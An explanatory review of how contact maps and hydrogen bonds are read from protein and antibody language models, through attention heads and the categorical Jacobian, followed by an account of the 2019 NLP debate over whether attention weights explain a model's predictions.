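A logit is the raw score the model gives an amino acid before softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The array has four indices, and for a protein of 150 residues it has 150 × 20 × 150 × 20 entries, or nine million. You can picture it as an L × L grid, where L is the number of residues, with a 20 × 20 table in each cell.

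Reducing the array to a contact map means replacing each table with one number. Take the imaginary family in which lysine at position 10 goes with glutamate at position 60 and glutamate at 10 goes with lysine at 60. The input sequence has lysine at position 10. Suppose that replacing it with glutamate raises the logit for lysine at position 60 by 3 and lowers the logit for glutamate by 3. For these two amino acids, the table is:

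| Residue placed at position 10 | Change for lysine at 60 | Change for glutamate at 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Lysine (the original) | 0 | 0 |
| Glutamate | +3 | −3 |

The next step centres the values by subtracting averages. In this small table, subtracting each column's mean gives −1.5 and +1.5 in the first row, and +1.5 and −1.5 in the second. Opposite charges now have positive values and like charges have negative ones. The score for the pair is the square root of the sum of the squared values, which is 3. If changing residue 10 had no effect on the predictions at some other position, the score for that pair would be zero. The full procedure also makes the array symmetric and ends by applying APC to the map of scores.

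The centred table resembles a table of Potts couplings, and when the model is a Potts model, it is exactly the centred coupling table. In a Potts model, the logit for amino acid b at position j is hⱼ(b) plus the sum of the couplings eᵢⱼ(sᵢ, b) over every other position i. Replacing residue sᵢ with a changes the logit by eᵢⱼ(a, b) − eᵢⱼ(sᵢ, b). The second term does not depend on a, so centring removes it and leaves the centred couplings. Researchers can therefore compare a language model's couplings with a Potts model's entry by entry, which helps them judge whether the signal is coevolution.

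The name "categorical" refers to swapping one amino acid for another. An ordinary Jacobian uses derivatives, which describe the effect of very small changes to the input, and ESM-2 hardly responds to such changes. Zhang and colleagues found that larger changes produced better contact maps and that full substitutions worked best.

They tested the method on 1,431 proteins with the 3-billion-parameter version of ESM-2. Long-range precision at L/2 averaged 0.80, compared with 0.67 for a linear model fitted to each family's alignment. ESM-2 also comes with an attention-based readout like the one that Rao and colleagues built, and this did better still, at 0.87. So the attention maps gave the more accurate contacts even in the study that introduced the Jacobian. (Thorstenson attributes the 0.80 to the 650-million-parameter model and the top L pairs, but Zhang and colleagues specify the larger model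 and the top L/2.)

These figures are high partly because of the benchmark. Zhang and colleagues used only proteins with more than 1,000 sequences in their alignments, so every family was well represented in the sequence databases. Their looser cutoff of 10 Å also makes the test easier.

### Averaging a few heads

In June 2026, Thorstenson returned to attention with a simpler readout than the regression. It scores every head separately by its precision at L/2 on ten proteins with known structures. It then takes the K best heads and averages their corrected maps:

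S = (A₁ + A₂ + … + A_K) / K

The ranking hardly depends on which proteins provide the labels. In the 650-million-parameter ESM-2, Thorstenson compared top-ten lists based on small random samples with a list based on 50 proteins. With ten proteins, the lists were nearly always identical. With three, they still mostly agreed, and precision on 50 other proteins did not drop.

Thorstenson then compared the average of ten heads with the best single head and with the categorical Jacobian, using 200 proteins from Zhang and colleagues' benchmark. The figures are long-range precision at L/2, with the 8 Å cutoff.

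| Model | Heads | Best single head | Average of ten heads | Categorical Jacobian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESM-2, 8 million parameters | 120 | 0.249 | 0.211 | 0.234 |
| ESM-2, 35 million | 240 | 0.455 | 0.483 | 0.473 |
| ESM-2, 150 million | 600 | 0.626 | 0.667 | 0.655 |
| ESM-2, 650 million | 660 | 0.678 | 0.762 | 0.733 |
| ESM-2, 3 billion | 1,440 | 0.722 | 0.790 | 0.742 |
| ESM-1b | 660 | 0.564 | 0.661 | 0.641 |
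| AMPLIFY-350M | 480 | 0.510 | 0.539 | 0.490* |
| ProtT5-XL | 768 | 0.644 | 0.727 | 0.700* |
| ProGen2-xlarge | 512 | 0.193 | 0.112 | 0.056* |

Suitable logits were not available for the starred entries, so Thorstenson used a version of the Jacobian that measures how far the residues' vectors move. The two versions had almost the same precision (0.732 and 0.733) in the 650-million-parameter ESM-2, where both work. *Detecting and quantifying overparametrization in RNA language models with REDIAL* (2026) also perturbs the input of RNA models, and reports a better signal-to-noise ratio than the original Jacobian.

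Ten heads beat the Jacobian in every model except the smallest, although often by only one to three points. In a newer model, the 300-million-parameter ESM Cambrian, the two performed almost equally. Adding the Jacobian's scores to the averaged attention did not raise precision, evidently because the pairs that only the Jacobian selects include too few extra contacts. The two methods share 59% of all the pairs that either one selects, so if each selected 100 pairs, about 74 would be the same.

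The difference in computing time is much larger. The Jacobian needs one forward pass (a run of the model) for the original sequence and 19 for each position, so a protein of 150 residues takes 2,851 passes. Attention readouts need only one, because the model computes its attention weights in every pass. On the same hardware, the 650-million-parameter ESM-2 took a median of 30 seconds per protein for the Jacobian and 0.05 seconds for the average of heads. With the 3-billion-parameter model, the Jacobian took about 1,600 times as long as the average of heads.

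The choice between averaging and regression seems to matter little. In Rao and colleagues' results, the regression scored 41.1% at L and the plain average of ten heads scored 38.5%, although Thorstenson writes that they found the average more accurate. Thorstenson may have been thinking of another of their findings, that averaging ten heads of ESM-1b beat the full regression on all the other models they tested. In Thorstenson's own comparison, on 29 proteins screened for similarity to the training data, the two methods were indistinguishable at 0.459 and 0.457 when each had 50 labelled proteins to learn from. Nine other ways of combining the maps, such as taking the largest value for each pair, improved on the average only slightly, if at all.

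The choice of test proteins probably affects precision more than the method of combining heads does. Averaging ten ESM-1b heads gives a precision at L/2 of 49.4% in Rao and colleagues' results and 66.1% in Thorstenson's. The procedures are nearly the same, but Thorstenson's proteins come from a benchmark restricted to large families.

### Why the best number of heads varies

Averaging attention heads works when several heads detect the same contacts but make different errors. The shared contacts stay strong in the average, while an error made by one head is diluted. Adding heads beyond the good ones adds errors without adding contacts. In the smallest ESM-2, averaging three heads gives a precision of 0.275, but averaging ten gives 0.211, which is lower than the best head alone. AMPLIFY-350M also does best with three heads, and its precision falls by 1.7 points with ten and 6.9 points with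 twenty.

Thorstenson relates the best number of heads to average, K, to how often one head dominates. Dominance here means the share of proteins for which the best head overall is also the best for that protein. This share is 69% in the smallest ESM-2 and 70% in AMPLIFY-350M, and both models do best with three heads. It is between 27% and 45% in ESM-1b, the 650-million-parameter ESM-2 and ProtT5-XL. The best head varies more between proteins in these models, and Thorstenson finds that averaging seven to ten heads works well.

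However, the rule fails for the other three sizes of ESM-2. One head is best for 82% of proteins in the 35-million-parameter version, 83% in the 150-million version and 79% in the 3-billion version, so each should need very few heads. But their best results came from averaging 7, 20 and 10 heads, respectively. Thorstenson acknowledges only the 3-billion version as an exception, and suggests that many of its 1,440 heads carry the same contact information.

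The statistic probably fails because it describes only the top head. Even if one head is the best for four proteins out of five, it may be barely better than the next nine, and then averaging all ten would help. The number of heads to include, K, depends on how good the lower-ranked heads are and whether their errors differ. Trying several values of K on the labelled proteins already used to rank the heads would test this.

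### What "unsupervised" means

Rao and colleagues call their contact prediction unsupervised, while Zhang and colleagues call the equivalent readout for ESM-2 supervised. Both descriptions are defensible because they refer to different stages. Pretraining used no structures, but fitting the readout required some to find and weight the useful heads. Rao and colleagues fitted theirs on 20 proteins and used 20 more for tuning. Thorstenson's readout uses ten proteins and fits no weights, but choosing heads by their precision on known contacts is still a form of supervision.

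The attention maps contain the contacts, but labels are needed to identify which maps to use, and this makes a large difference to precision. On the 29 screened proteins, averaging all 660 heads in the 650-million-parameter ESM-2 gave a precision at L/2 of 0.163. Averaging only the heads in the last 30% of layers gave 0.303, and the ten heads chosen with labels gave 0.459. The 0.303 result also depends partly on known structures, because the last layers were tried after earlier work found that heads aligned with contacts cluster there.

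The categorical Jacobian is closer to fully unsupervised, because applying it to a new model requires no structures. Zhang and colleagues did use known contacts when designing it, to compare the accuracy of the maps produced by small and large changes to the input. The regression fitted on Gremlin's predictions also requires no structures, but it does require alignments.

A study that reports "unsupervised" contact prediction from attention can support the claim that the model learned the contacts without structures, but locating those contacts in the attention weights may still have required structures.

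### The failure on left-to-right models

All of these methods work on models that use the residues on both sides of a hidden position. The ProGen2 models predict each residue only from those before it, and every readout did badly on the two that Thorstenson tested. In ProGen2-xlarge, which has 6.4 billion parameters, the best head scored 0.193, compared with 0.678 in an ESM-2 model a tenth of its size. In the other model, which has 2.7 billion parameters and was tested on a different set of 50 proteins, the best head scored 0.033 and the average of ten heads scored 0.023. Neither model has a small group of heads that stand out from the rest.

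Thorstenson suggests that left-to-right training may be the cause. In these models a residue can attend only to earlier ones, so residue 60 can attend to residue 10 but not the other way round. Thorstenson accepts that a contact map is still possible, since one direction is enough to mark a pair. The timing of the predictions might also matter. A left-to-right model predicts residue 60 while processing residue 59, so attention to a residue that touches residue 60 could appear in the row for residue 59. A readout that counts only exact matches would then miss some contacts.

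The comparison cannot isolate the cause, because Thorstenson notes that the tested models also differ in other ways, such as architecture, training data, size and year of release. Both left-to-right models are from the ProGen2 family, so anything peculiar to that family would affect both. Thorstenson proposes testing a left-to-right model from another family, or training ProGen2's architecture to fill in hidden residues.

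Left-to-right training may not always be an obstacle. Mukherjee reports that Sergey Ovchinnikov, a co-author of both the regression and the Jacobian studies, said the categorical Jacobian can pinpoint RNA interactions in Evo 2, a left-to-right model of DNA. This claim is second-hand, has no precision figure, and concerns a different kind of molecule. If it is right, the direction of training alone would not explain the failure on ProGen2.

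## Contacts and hydrogen bonds read from antibody models

Some of the most specific claims about attention come from models trained on antibodies, the proteins the immune system uses to recognise foreign material such as viruses and bacteria. Researchers have reported attention heads that link two touching residues in an Alzheimer's drug, two hydrogen-bonded residues in an antibody against the COVID-19 virus, and residues that bind an antibody's target. The first two claims rest mainly on hand-picked examples. Antibodies also resemble one another so closely that a head could link two touching residues without responding to anything specific to that antibody.

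### The parts of an antibody

A typical antibody is Y-shaped and has four chains, two identical heavy ones and two identical light ones. Each chain folds into compact units called domains. The first domain of every chain is variable, meaning it differs between antibodies. The remaining domains, one in each light chain and three in each heavy chain, are constant, and antibodies of the same class share them. At the tip of each arm, a heavy and a light variable domain sit side by side and bind the target, called the antigen.

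A heavy chain's variable domain has about 120 residues. Most belong to the framework, two stacked sheets of strands that look much the same in every antibody. Three loops in each variable domain, the complementarity-determining regions or CDRs, vary far more and do most of the binding. The residues that take part in binding form the paratope. *Evaluating Protein Language Models as Antibody Structure Learners* (Pencharz, 2023), a master's thesis, cites an estimate that only 20–33% of CDR residues take part in binding.

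Immune cells build the gene for an antibody's variable domain by joining inherited segments at random, then mutate it after the antibody meets an antigen. The third CDR of the heavy chain (CDR3) spans the joins, so it varies the most in both sequence and length. In an alignment of antibodies, the framework columns therefore hardly change and the CDR3 columns change with little shared history, so neither is ideal for detecting coevolution.

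Researchers compare antibodies of different lengths using standard numbering schemes that give corresponding residues the same number. In the widely used IMGT scheme, CDR3 runs from position 105 to 117.

### A contact in aducanumab

Leem, Mitchell and colleagues (2022) trained AntiBERTa, a masked language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads, on 42 million heavy-chain and 15 million light-chain human antibody sequences, without any structures (*Deciphering the language of antibodies using self-supervised learning*). Their main structural example is aducanumab, an antibody drug that binds the beta-amyloid protein. The sixth head of the last layer gives a high weight to the pair formed by a tyrosine in CDR1 (Tyr37) and an arginine in CDR3 (Arg108). The two residues touch in the crystal structure 6CO3.

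The crystal structure dates from 2018, three years before Leem and colleagues' preprint, although they describe it as later confirmation. It could have influenced which pair the team chose to show, but not the attention weights, because AntiBERTa trained only on sequences.

The pair may also be easy to guess. Pencharz found that a few CDR contacts occur in more than 90% of antibody structures, and that most of these join CDR1 to CDR3 in the heavy chain. If positions 37 and 108 touch in most antibodies, the pair could have been predicted from a fixed list of common contacts, without using aducanumab's sequence. Counting how often the two positions touch in other antibodies would show whether this is the case.

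Leem and colleagues give two more examples, Trp57 with Thr110 in the drug canakinumab and Ala35 with Pro58 in an antibody against the protein CD73. All three pairs join two different CDRs. This may partly reflect AntiBERTa's general attention pattern, since the team reports higher attention to CDR3 and to positions that differ from the inherited gene segments. In aducanumab, Trp57 receives high attention from residues elsewhere in the heavy chain. If a head gives position 57 high weights from all positions, some of those pairs would be contacts. The average product correction would reduce this effect, but the aducanumab heatmap shows uncorrected attention scores.

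### Choosing one pair from a million

A domain of 120 residues has 7,140 pairs, and AntiBERTa has 144 heads, so a single antibody yields about a million combinations of head and pair. With that many combinations, someone looking for an example of attention that matches a contact or hydrogen bond will almost certainly find one.

If the heads encoded nothing about structure and their largest weights fell on random pairs, some of those pairs would still be contacts. In the proteins that Vig and colleagues studied, 1.3% of pairs were contacts, which is enough to produce plenty of examples by chance. The share should be higher in a chain this short, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the length and the number of contacts does not.

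| Pairs inspected | Number of pairs | Contacts expected by chance | Probability of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest weight of each last-layer head | 12 | 0.2 | 15% |
| Ten largest weights of each last-layer head | 120 | 1.6 | 79% |
| Largest weight of every head | 144 | 1.9 | 85% |
| Ten largest weights of every head | 1,440 | 18.7 | Over 99.9% |

The aducanumab contact may still reflect something real, since attention weights in a trained model are far from random. But such an example would probably turn up even if it didn't, so it is very weak evidence. The evidence would be much stronger if Leem and colleagues had chosen the head using one set of antibodies and then reported how many of its largest weights fell on contacts in another.

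They do report that, in aggregate, attention between non-adjacent residues is "slightly higher" when the residues are in contact (p < 10⁻¹⁰). The small p-value mostly reflects the amount of data. With one map from each of 100 antibodies, about 9,300 of 714,000 pairs would be contacts, and if the pairs were independent, a difference of only 0.07 standard deviations would give a p-value that small.

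Even that small difference might have nothing to do with folding. The comparison excludes only adjacent residues, so it still includes pairs two positions apart, whose central carbons can be at most about 7.3 Å apart. Under an 8 Å cutoff, these pairs count as contacts in any fold. If attention is generally higher between near neighbours in the chain, these pairs raise the average for contacts. The usual six-position rule would avoid this problem.

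In their 2021 preprint, Leem and colleagues cautioned that the attention scores do not always have a clear relationship to structure and function. They proposed a head-by-head analysis like the one Vig and colleagues had done on general proteins.

### A bond that never varies

The most certain contact in a variable domain is the disulphide bond between Cys23 and Cys104, a covalent link that helps hold the two sheets together. When Leem and colleagues ran aducanumab through both models, they found high attention between the two cysteines in the general protein model ProtBERT but not in AntiBERTa. They suggest that AntiBERTa attends to features that matter for binding a particular antigen, since nearly all antibodies have this bond.

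The training task offers a simpler explanation. AntiBERTa learned to fill in hidden residues, and a residue that is almost always the same needs no partner to predict it. Mutual information puts a number on how much one position helps in predicting another:

I(X; Y) = Σ p(a, b) log₂ [ p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b)) ]

The sum runs over every combination of an amino acid a at one position and b at the other. In the imaginary family with lysine and glutamate at positions 10 and 60, where 960 of 1,000 sequences have one of each, the mutual information is 0.76 bits. Mutual information cannot exceed the uncertainty at either position alone. If 999 of 1,000 antibodies have cysteine at position 23, the uncertainty there is 0.011 bits, so the mutual information between positions 23 and 104 can be no higher than that.

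ProtBERT, by contrast, was trained on proteins in general, where a given position may or may not hold a cysteine, and an unpaired cysteine elsewhere in the chain makes one more likely. Attention between cysteines therefore helps ProtBERT predict hidden residues, and the same pattern would carry over when it processes an antibody. This explanation is untested, and the comparison comes from a single antibody. But it fits AntiBERTa's average uncertainty about hidden antibody residues, which is equivalent to choosing among 1.43 equally likely amino acids (1.72 for ProtBERT). Most of the residues are nearly certain from the shared template.

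If this is right, training only on antibodies does little to make a model link framework residues that touch, because most of them barely vary. An antibody-only model should do worse than a general model at predicting an antibody's contact map, even though it is better at predicting the residues.

### Contact maps from antibody models

Pencharz's thesis applied the logistic-regression readout of Rao and colleagues to the heavy chains of 1,942 antibodies, using 20 to fit the regression and the rest to test it. The antibody models were AbLang, AntiBERTy and an unpublished model from the company Bayer. AntiBERTa was not included, but AbLang has the same size and layout, with 86 million parameters and 144 heads. These are the precisions at L for the best model of each type.

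| Contacts scored | Best antibody model (AbLang) | Best general model (ProtT5) |
|---|---|---|
| Long-range contacts | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| Contacts involving a CDR residue | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| Contacts found in 0.1% to 90% of antibodies | 0.28 | 0.42 |

Antibodies share a fold, and most of their framework contacts recur in every structure, which makes ProtT5's perfect long-range score less impressive. But the regression did not supply those contacts by itself. When Pencharz fitted it to a model with random parameters, the predictions had no visible pattern. The most confident predictions from the large general models fell on the recurring framework contacts, while those from the antibody models, which were trained only on antibodies, were scattered.

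Size explains some of the gap, because ProtT5 has 3 billion parameters. But an 85-million-parameter version of ESM also did substantially better than antibody models of almost the same size, even with a regression fitted to general proteins. Fitting the regression to antibodies instead of general proteins raised the long-range precision of the full-sized ESM-1b by 16%, so the heads that matter for antibodies apparently differ somewhat from those for other proteins.

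The general models' advantage depends on finding those heads. When Pencharz skipped the regression and summed the absolute values of all the corrected attention maps, the general models were no longer clearly better, except at longer ranges in ESM-1b.

The antibody models predicted missing antibody residues, their training task, more accurately than the general models did. Yet Pencharz found no useful relationship between a sequence's perplexity and the precision of its contact map, whereas Rao and colleagues had seen precision rise as perplexity fell in general models. A model that predicts residues from a shared template can lower its perplexity without learning which residues are in contact.

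None of the models did well where antibodies differ most. Precision was poor for heavy-chain CDR3 loops of unusual length, even though Pencharz had excluded loops longer than 13 residues. For contacts found in fewer than 0.1% of antibodies, 73% of which involve a CDR, the trained models did no better than the model with random parameters. More flexible readouts, such as random forests, improved the results for CDR contacts but still could not predict exceptionally rare ones precisely. Attention in these models therefore contains a good deal of information about how antibodies fold in general, but much less about what distinguishes a particular antibody.

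### A hydrogen bond in an antibody against COVID-19

The model in *S²ALM* (Yin, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) has the same architecture as the 650-million-parameter ESM-2. Yin, Zhou and colleagues report that, in the heavy chain of STE90-C11, an antibody that neutralises the COVID-19 virus, the third head of the last layer gives a high weight to the pair Trp157 and Ser183. These two residues form a hydrogen bond in the crystal structure 7B3O.

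S²ALM was trained on 75 million sequences and 11.7 million structures, most of which were computer predictions. The program Foldseek converted each structure into a string with one letter per residue, using an alphabet of 20 letters. Each letter encodes how a residue is positioned relative to its nearest neighbours in the fold. During training, the model had to restore corrupted letters in both the sequence and the structure string, and to judge whether a sequence and a structure string belonged together. Learning which residues are close in space would help directly with these tasks.

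The training set also included about 10,000 experimental antibody structures from the public database that holds 7B3O, so it may well have included 7B3O itself. Detecting the hydrogen bond is therefore not evidence that structure emerges from sequence. Yin and colleagues take it as support for adding structures to the training data, but they would need to show that ESM-2, which trained only on sequences, misses the bond. They compare S²ALM with ESM-2 in other analyses but not in this one.

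DeepAb, an antibody structure predictor from 2021, did not learn from sequences alone. According to Pencharz, it combines a recurrent network pretrained on about 118,000 antibody sequences with a second network that uses attention to predict distances and angles between residues. The second network was trained on known structures, and its training penalised errors in the predicted geometry, so attention between touching residues would show that this supervision worked.

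The S²ALM pair, residues 157 and 183, is most likely in the heavy chain's first constant domain. Yin and colleagues do not identify the domain, but the variable domain ends at around residue 120. The spacing also fits, because in human IgG1, the most common type of antibody in the blood, the first constant domain has exactly one tryptophan, with a serine 26 positions after it. If these are the two residues, the same bond should be present in every antibody with this domain. It would give no information about how STE90-C11 recognises the virus, and finding it in a thousand antibodies would count as a single observation.

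It is also a single example from a large pool. The heavy-chain fragment that researchers usually crystallise has about 220 residues, which form 24,090 pairs. At 1.1 hydrogen bonds per residue, about 1% of those pairs would be bonded. Even if the weights were random, the ten largest weights from each of the last layer's 20 heads would include at least one bonded pair 87% of the time.

### How to test for hydrogen bonds

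A head's attention can match hydrogen bonds well even if the head doesn't respond to them. In a helix, each residue's backbone forms a hydrogen bond with the residue four places further along. *Pre-training Protein Language Models with Label-Agnostic Binding Pairs Enhances Performance* (2020) reports heads in layers 3 to 9 that attend to roughly every fourth residue, and links this pattern to these bonds. Its example is one helix of a designed protein. A head that always attended four places ahead would show the same pattern in a helix, and would also show it in a loop, where these bonds are absent.

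Separating the effect of position from everything else would help to rule this out. *Protein Language Models Diverge from Natural Language* (2026) adapts a method from text models that approximates each attention score, before softmax, as a sum:

score(i, j) ≈ a(i − j) + b(kⱼ) + c(qᵢ)

The term a depends only on how far apart the residues are in the chain, b only on the key of the residue receiving attention, and c only on the query of the residue giving it. Softmax is applied along each row, where c is the same for every j, so c has no effect on the weights. A head that always attends four places ahead would have a large a at that distance. None of the three terms depends on both residues' vectors, so a response to one particular bond would have to appear in the remainder after subtracting their sum.

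No published study seems to have tested attention against hydrogen bonds using controls matched for distance. Antibodies would suit such a test because neighbouring strands in their sheets mostly run in opposite directions. Along two such strands, pairs of facing residues alternate between sharing two backbone hydrogen bonds and sharing none. Their central carbons are about 5.5 Å apart in the bonded pairs and 4.5 Å in the others, so both kinds are contacts. The following weights for two heads on one pair of strands are made up.

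| Facing residues | Hydrogen-bonded? | Weight in head A | Weight in head B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 and 40 | Yes | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| 21 and 39 | No | 0.08 | 0.45 |
| 22 and 38 | Yes | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| 23 and 37 | No | 0.10 | 0.43 |

Both heads identify contacts, but only head A distinguishes bonded pairs from unbonded ones. A full test would compare each bonded pair with unbonded pairs that have a similar distance in space, have the same separation in the chain and are in the same part of the antibody. For bonds between side chains, the unbonded pairs should also contain a possible donor and acceptor. The score would be the fraction of comparisons in which the bonded pair has the larger attention weight, and a score of 50% would mean that the weights give no information about bonding.

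To address the weaknesses of the published examples, researchers should choose the attention head on one group of antibodies and score it on another with different inherited gene segments. They should also count each aligned pair of positions only once, so that a bond shared by all antibodies does not dominate the result.

### Attention on binding sites

In *BCRInsight*, Zhao, Lou and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test on the model of that name, another antibody model with 144 heads. They compared residues with high and low attention in 900 antibody sequences with known paratopes. They report that 77% of residues in the top 1% of attention scores bind the antigen, compared with about 23% in low-attention regions. Average attention to binding residues was highest in layer 9, and attention to the other residues stayed low throughout.

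This result concerns binding sites, not contacts within the chain. Paratope residues touch the antigen, but BCRInsight's input doesn't include the antigen's sequence. Zhao and colleagues describe high-weight pairs in an influenza antibody as matching long-range contacts at its interface with the virus, but each of those weights links two antibody residues, so attention can at most reflect where antibodies tend to bind.

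The model was trained on more than unlabelled sequences, although the paper's abstract suggests otherwise. Its input included each antibody's class and the names of its gene segments, and part of the training grouped sequences by the type of immune cell they came from. None of this is structural information, but cell type is related to binding because cells that have been exposed to an antigen carry mutations selected for binding.

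The two percentages are hard to interpret, partly because they add up to 100%. If 20–33% of about 30 CDR residues bind, a chain of 120 residues has 6 to 10 binding residues, or 5–8% of the chain. If the low-attention regions make up the rest of the chain, their binding rate cannot be 23%, which is far above that average. The 23% may instead be the share of top-scoring residues that do not bind, or the share of binding residues that lie outside the high-attention regions.

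Whether simply guessing "CDR" would do as well depends on which reading is correct. If 77% of the top-scoring residues bind, attention does much better than labelling every CDR residue as binding, which would be right only 20–33% of the time. But the top 1% of residues is only about one per chain. The fair comparison is a rule that picks the position that binds most often in other antibodies, probably somewhere in CDR3. If, on the other hand, 77% of binding residues lie in high-attention regions, guessing the CDRs could easily match it, because they contain most of the paratope. The main results include neither baseline. (Zhao and colleagues also ran gradient and mutation tests, which concern what the model uses to predict cell type.)

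Other work suggests that attention in antibody models goes to whichever residues are informative for the task, including some that do not bind. Liu, Zhang and Zhang (2025), in *Exploring Protein Language Model Architecture-Induced Biases for Antibody Comprehension*, trained classifiers to distinguish macaque antibodies by their target, then examined which residues received attention from the token that summarises the sequence. In a 16-layer antibody model, attention peaked at the three CDRs and increased from CDR1 to CDR3. It was also high over the first 15 residues, which are part of the framework and help identify the inherited gene segment.

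In *Supervised fine-tuning of pre-trained antibody language models improves antigen specificity prediction*, Wang, Patsenker and colleagues (2025) trained the last three layers of four antibody models to predict whether an antibody binds the spike protein of the COVID-19 virus or an influenza protein. After training, average attention across 50 antibodies for each target was higher in the CDRs, especially CDR3. They caution that this pattern may not correspond in any simple way to interactions between residues. A classifier can use information about which amino acids the CDRs contain even if no attention head represents which of them touch.

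## The case that attention weights do not explain a model's output

An attention heatmap of an antibody can convince a biologist because it highlights the loops that bind the antigen, and still misrepresent how the model reached its output. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) calls an explanation plausible if people find it convincing and faithful if it reflects how the model works, and warns against confusing the two. For example, a program trained on human-written justifications might produce a persuasive reason for another model's decision without any access to that model's workings.

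To test whether attention weights faithfully explain a model's output, researchers have to compare the weights with the model's behaviour. A crystal structure cannot show this, because it describes the protein, not the model's computation. Researchers first compared weights with behaviour systematically in 2019, on text classifiers.

### Different weights, same prediction

*Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) reasons that if attention weights faithfully explained a model's predictions, they would agree with other measures of each word's importance, and changing the weights would change the predictions. Jain and Wallace found that neither was consistently true.

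Most of their models read the text with a recurrent network, which passes information along the sentence in both directions, so the vector for each word can depend on every other word. A single attention layer then averages the word vectors hₜ using the weights αₜ, and a final layer turns the average into a probability:

p = σ(θ · Σₜ αₜhₜ)

Here θ is a learned vector, and σ converts any number into a value between 0 and 1.

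Jain and Wallace measured a word's importance in two ways. One was the gradient, which is how sensitive the output is to a small change in that word with the attention weights held fixed. The other was how far the output moved when they deleted the word. They compared rankings using Kendall's τ, which is the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Where the table gives a range, the two values are for the two classes.

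| Task | Attention and gradient, recurrent model | Attention and deletion, recurrent model | Attention and gradient, word-by-word model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDb) | 0.37 | 0.30–0.31 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Hockey or baseball posts | 0.08–0.13 | 0.05–0.14 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Type of anaemia, from hospital notes | 0.42–0.43 | 0.42–0.44 | 0.81 |
| Questions about CNN articles | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |
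| Questions that need two facts | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.84 |

A τ of 0.37 means the two rankings agree on about 68% of word pairs, compared with 50% by chance. Agreement is much better in the last column, which is for a simpler model where each word's vector depends on that word alone. Jain and Wallace suspect the recurrent network causes the low agreement. Its attention weights apply to vectors that may contain information from the whole text, but a heatmap shows each weight on a single word.

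Long texts contain many irrelevant words, and their arbitrary ranking could lower τ. Jain and Wallace acknowledge this, but point out that it should also lower the agreement between gradients and deletion. On average, τ between those two measures is at least 0.2 higher than τ between attention and either one. They also caution that neither measure is the ground truth for what matters to a model.

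For the other test, Jain and Wallace changed the attention weights and left the rest of the model alone. In one negative film review, the model gave a large weight to the word "waste" and put the probability of a positive review at 0.01. Shuffling the weights at random changed the output by a median of only 0.006. They then searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but barely changed the prediction. They found a set that emphasised "was" instead of "waste" and still gave 0.01. A reader who saw only the second set of weights would draw a different conclusion about the same prediction.

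The formula suggests how this can happen. Moving θ inside the sum gives each word a score, θ · hₜ, and the prediction depends only on the weighted average of those scores. If the recurrent network has encoded the review's negative sentiment in every word's hidden state, all the scores might lie between −4.8 and −4.4. Any attention weights would then give a probability between 0.008 and 0.012.

This result did not always hold. When a model judged from hospital notes that a patient had diabetes, changing the attention weights usually changed the prediction considerably. Jain and Wallace think a few words in those notes reveal the diagnosis, so the prediction depends on whether the model attends to them.

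### Erasing the items with the largest weights

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, used an easier test. They checked only whether the weights correctly rank the importance of the vectors that enter the attention layer, not of the original words. They set chosen weights to zero, rescaled the rest to sum to one, and reran the final layer.

In one set of models that Serrano and Smith tested, the last attention layer weighted whole sentences. They erased the top-weighted sentence from each document and, separately, a random one. Across four datasets, neither erasure changed the predicted class for 84% to 90% of documents. For another 8% to 12%, only erasing the top-weighted sentence changed it. The reverse was much rarer, so the largest weight does carry some information about importance.

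An item's attention weight may still reflect its importance even if erasing the item doesn't change the class. If several sentences in a document are clearly about sport, erasing one leaves enough evidence in the others. Serrano and Smith therefore also erased items one after another, starting with the largest weight, until the class changed, and then repeated this in the order given by the gradients. With a good ranking, the class should change after few erasures.

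The gradient order usually did better than the attention order. In 10 of the 16 models that mixed information between words before the attention layer, it needed fewer erasures to change the prediction for more than half of the documents. In all 16, the gradient order needed fewer erasures at least 1.6 times as often as the attention order did. Some models that attended to hundreds of words changed their prediction only after most of those words were erased, including many with tiny weights. In models with no mixing before the attention layer, attention did about as well as the gradients or better. Serrano and Smith conclude that attention "noisily predicts" importance.

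*Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) showed that a model can give certain words very little attention and still rely on them. A small weight in a protein model therefore does not prove that a residue had no influence. Deliberate deception is not much of a concern here, because no one has an evident reason to train a protein model to hide what it uses.

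### The reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the weak correlations convincing but objected to the swapped weights. A trained model computes its attention weights from the input, whereas Jain and Wallace had set them directly, separately for each text. Since no trained model had produced the swapped weights, it was unclear why they should count as a rival explanation. Jain and Wallace had conceded that the attention layer might be unlikely to produce them. An average IMDb review also has 179 words, so Jain and Wallace could adjust 179 weights while having to preserve only one probability.

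Wiegreffe and Pinter first checked whether the models needed learned attention weights. They trained versions with equal weights on every word and compared F1 scores. On one news dataset, the score was 0.964 with learned weights and 0.960 with equal ones. The largest drop was on the diabetes notes, from 0.775 to 0.706. If a model does equally well without learned weights, changing them will make little difference, and that result is no evidence about models that do need them.

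They then trained a rival model for each task, with the loss

loss = (difference in predictions) − λ × (difference in attention weights)

where a larger λ rewards attention that is less like the original model's. The rival had to produce its weights for every text from one set of parameters, which is much harder than adjusting them text by text. It still succeeded to a considerable extent. On IMDb, a rival matched the original's F1 score while its weights differed by 0.405 on average, on a scale from 0 for identical weights to 0.69 for no overlap. Jain and Wallace's hand-set weights had often come close to that maximum.

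Wiegreffe and Pinter tested whether the rival model's attention weights were as informative as the originals. They gave each set to a simple model that processed each word separately and had to average the words using those weights.

| Task | F1 with equal weights | F1 with the original model's weights | F1 with the rival's weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.404 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
| Anaemia | 0.873 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
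| Film reviews (SST) | 0.812 | 0.824 | 0.592 |
| Film reviews (IMDb) | 0.863 | 0.905 | 0.700 |

In three of the four tasks, the original weights were much more useful to a second model than the rival's weights, so they are not arbitrary. But this does not show that they faithfully explain the first model's output. The regression that Rao and colleagues fitted to ESM-1b's attention has the same limitation. It shows that the attention maps contain information about contacts, but not that ESM-1b uses that information.

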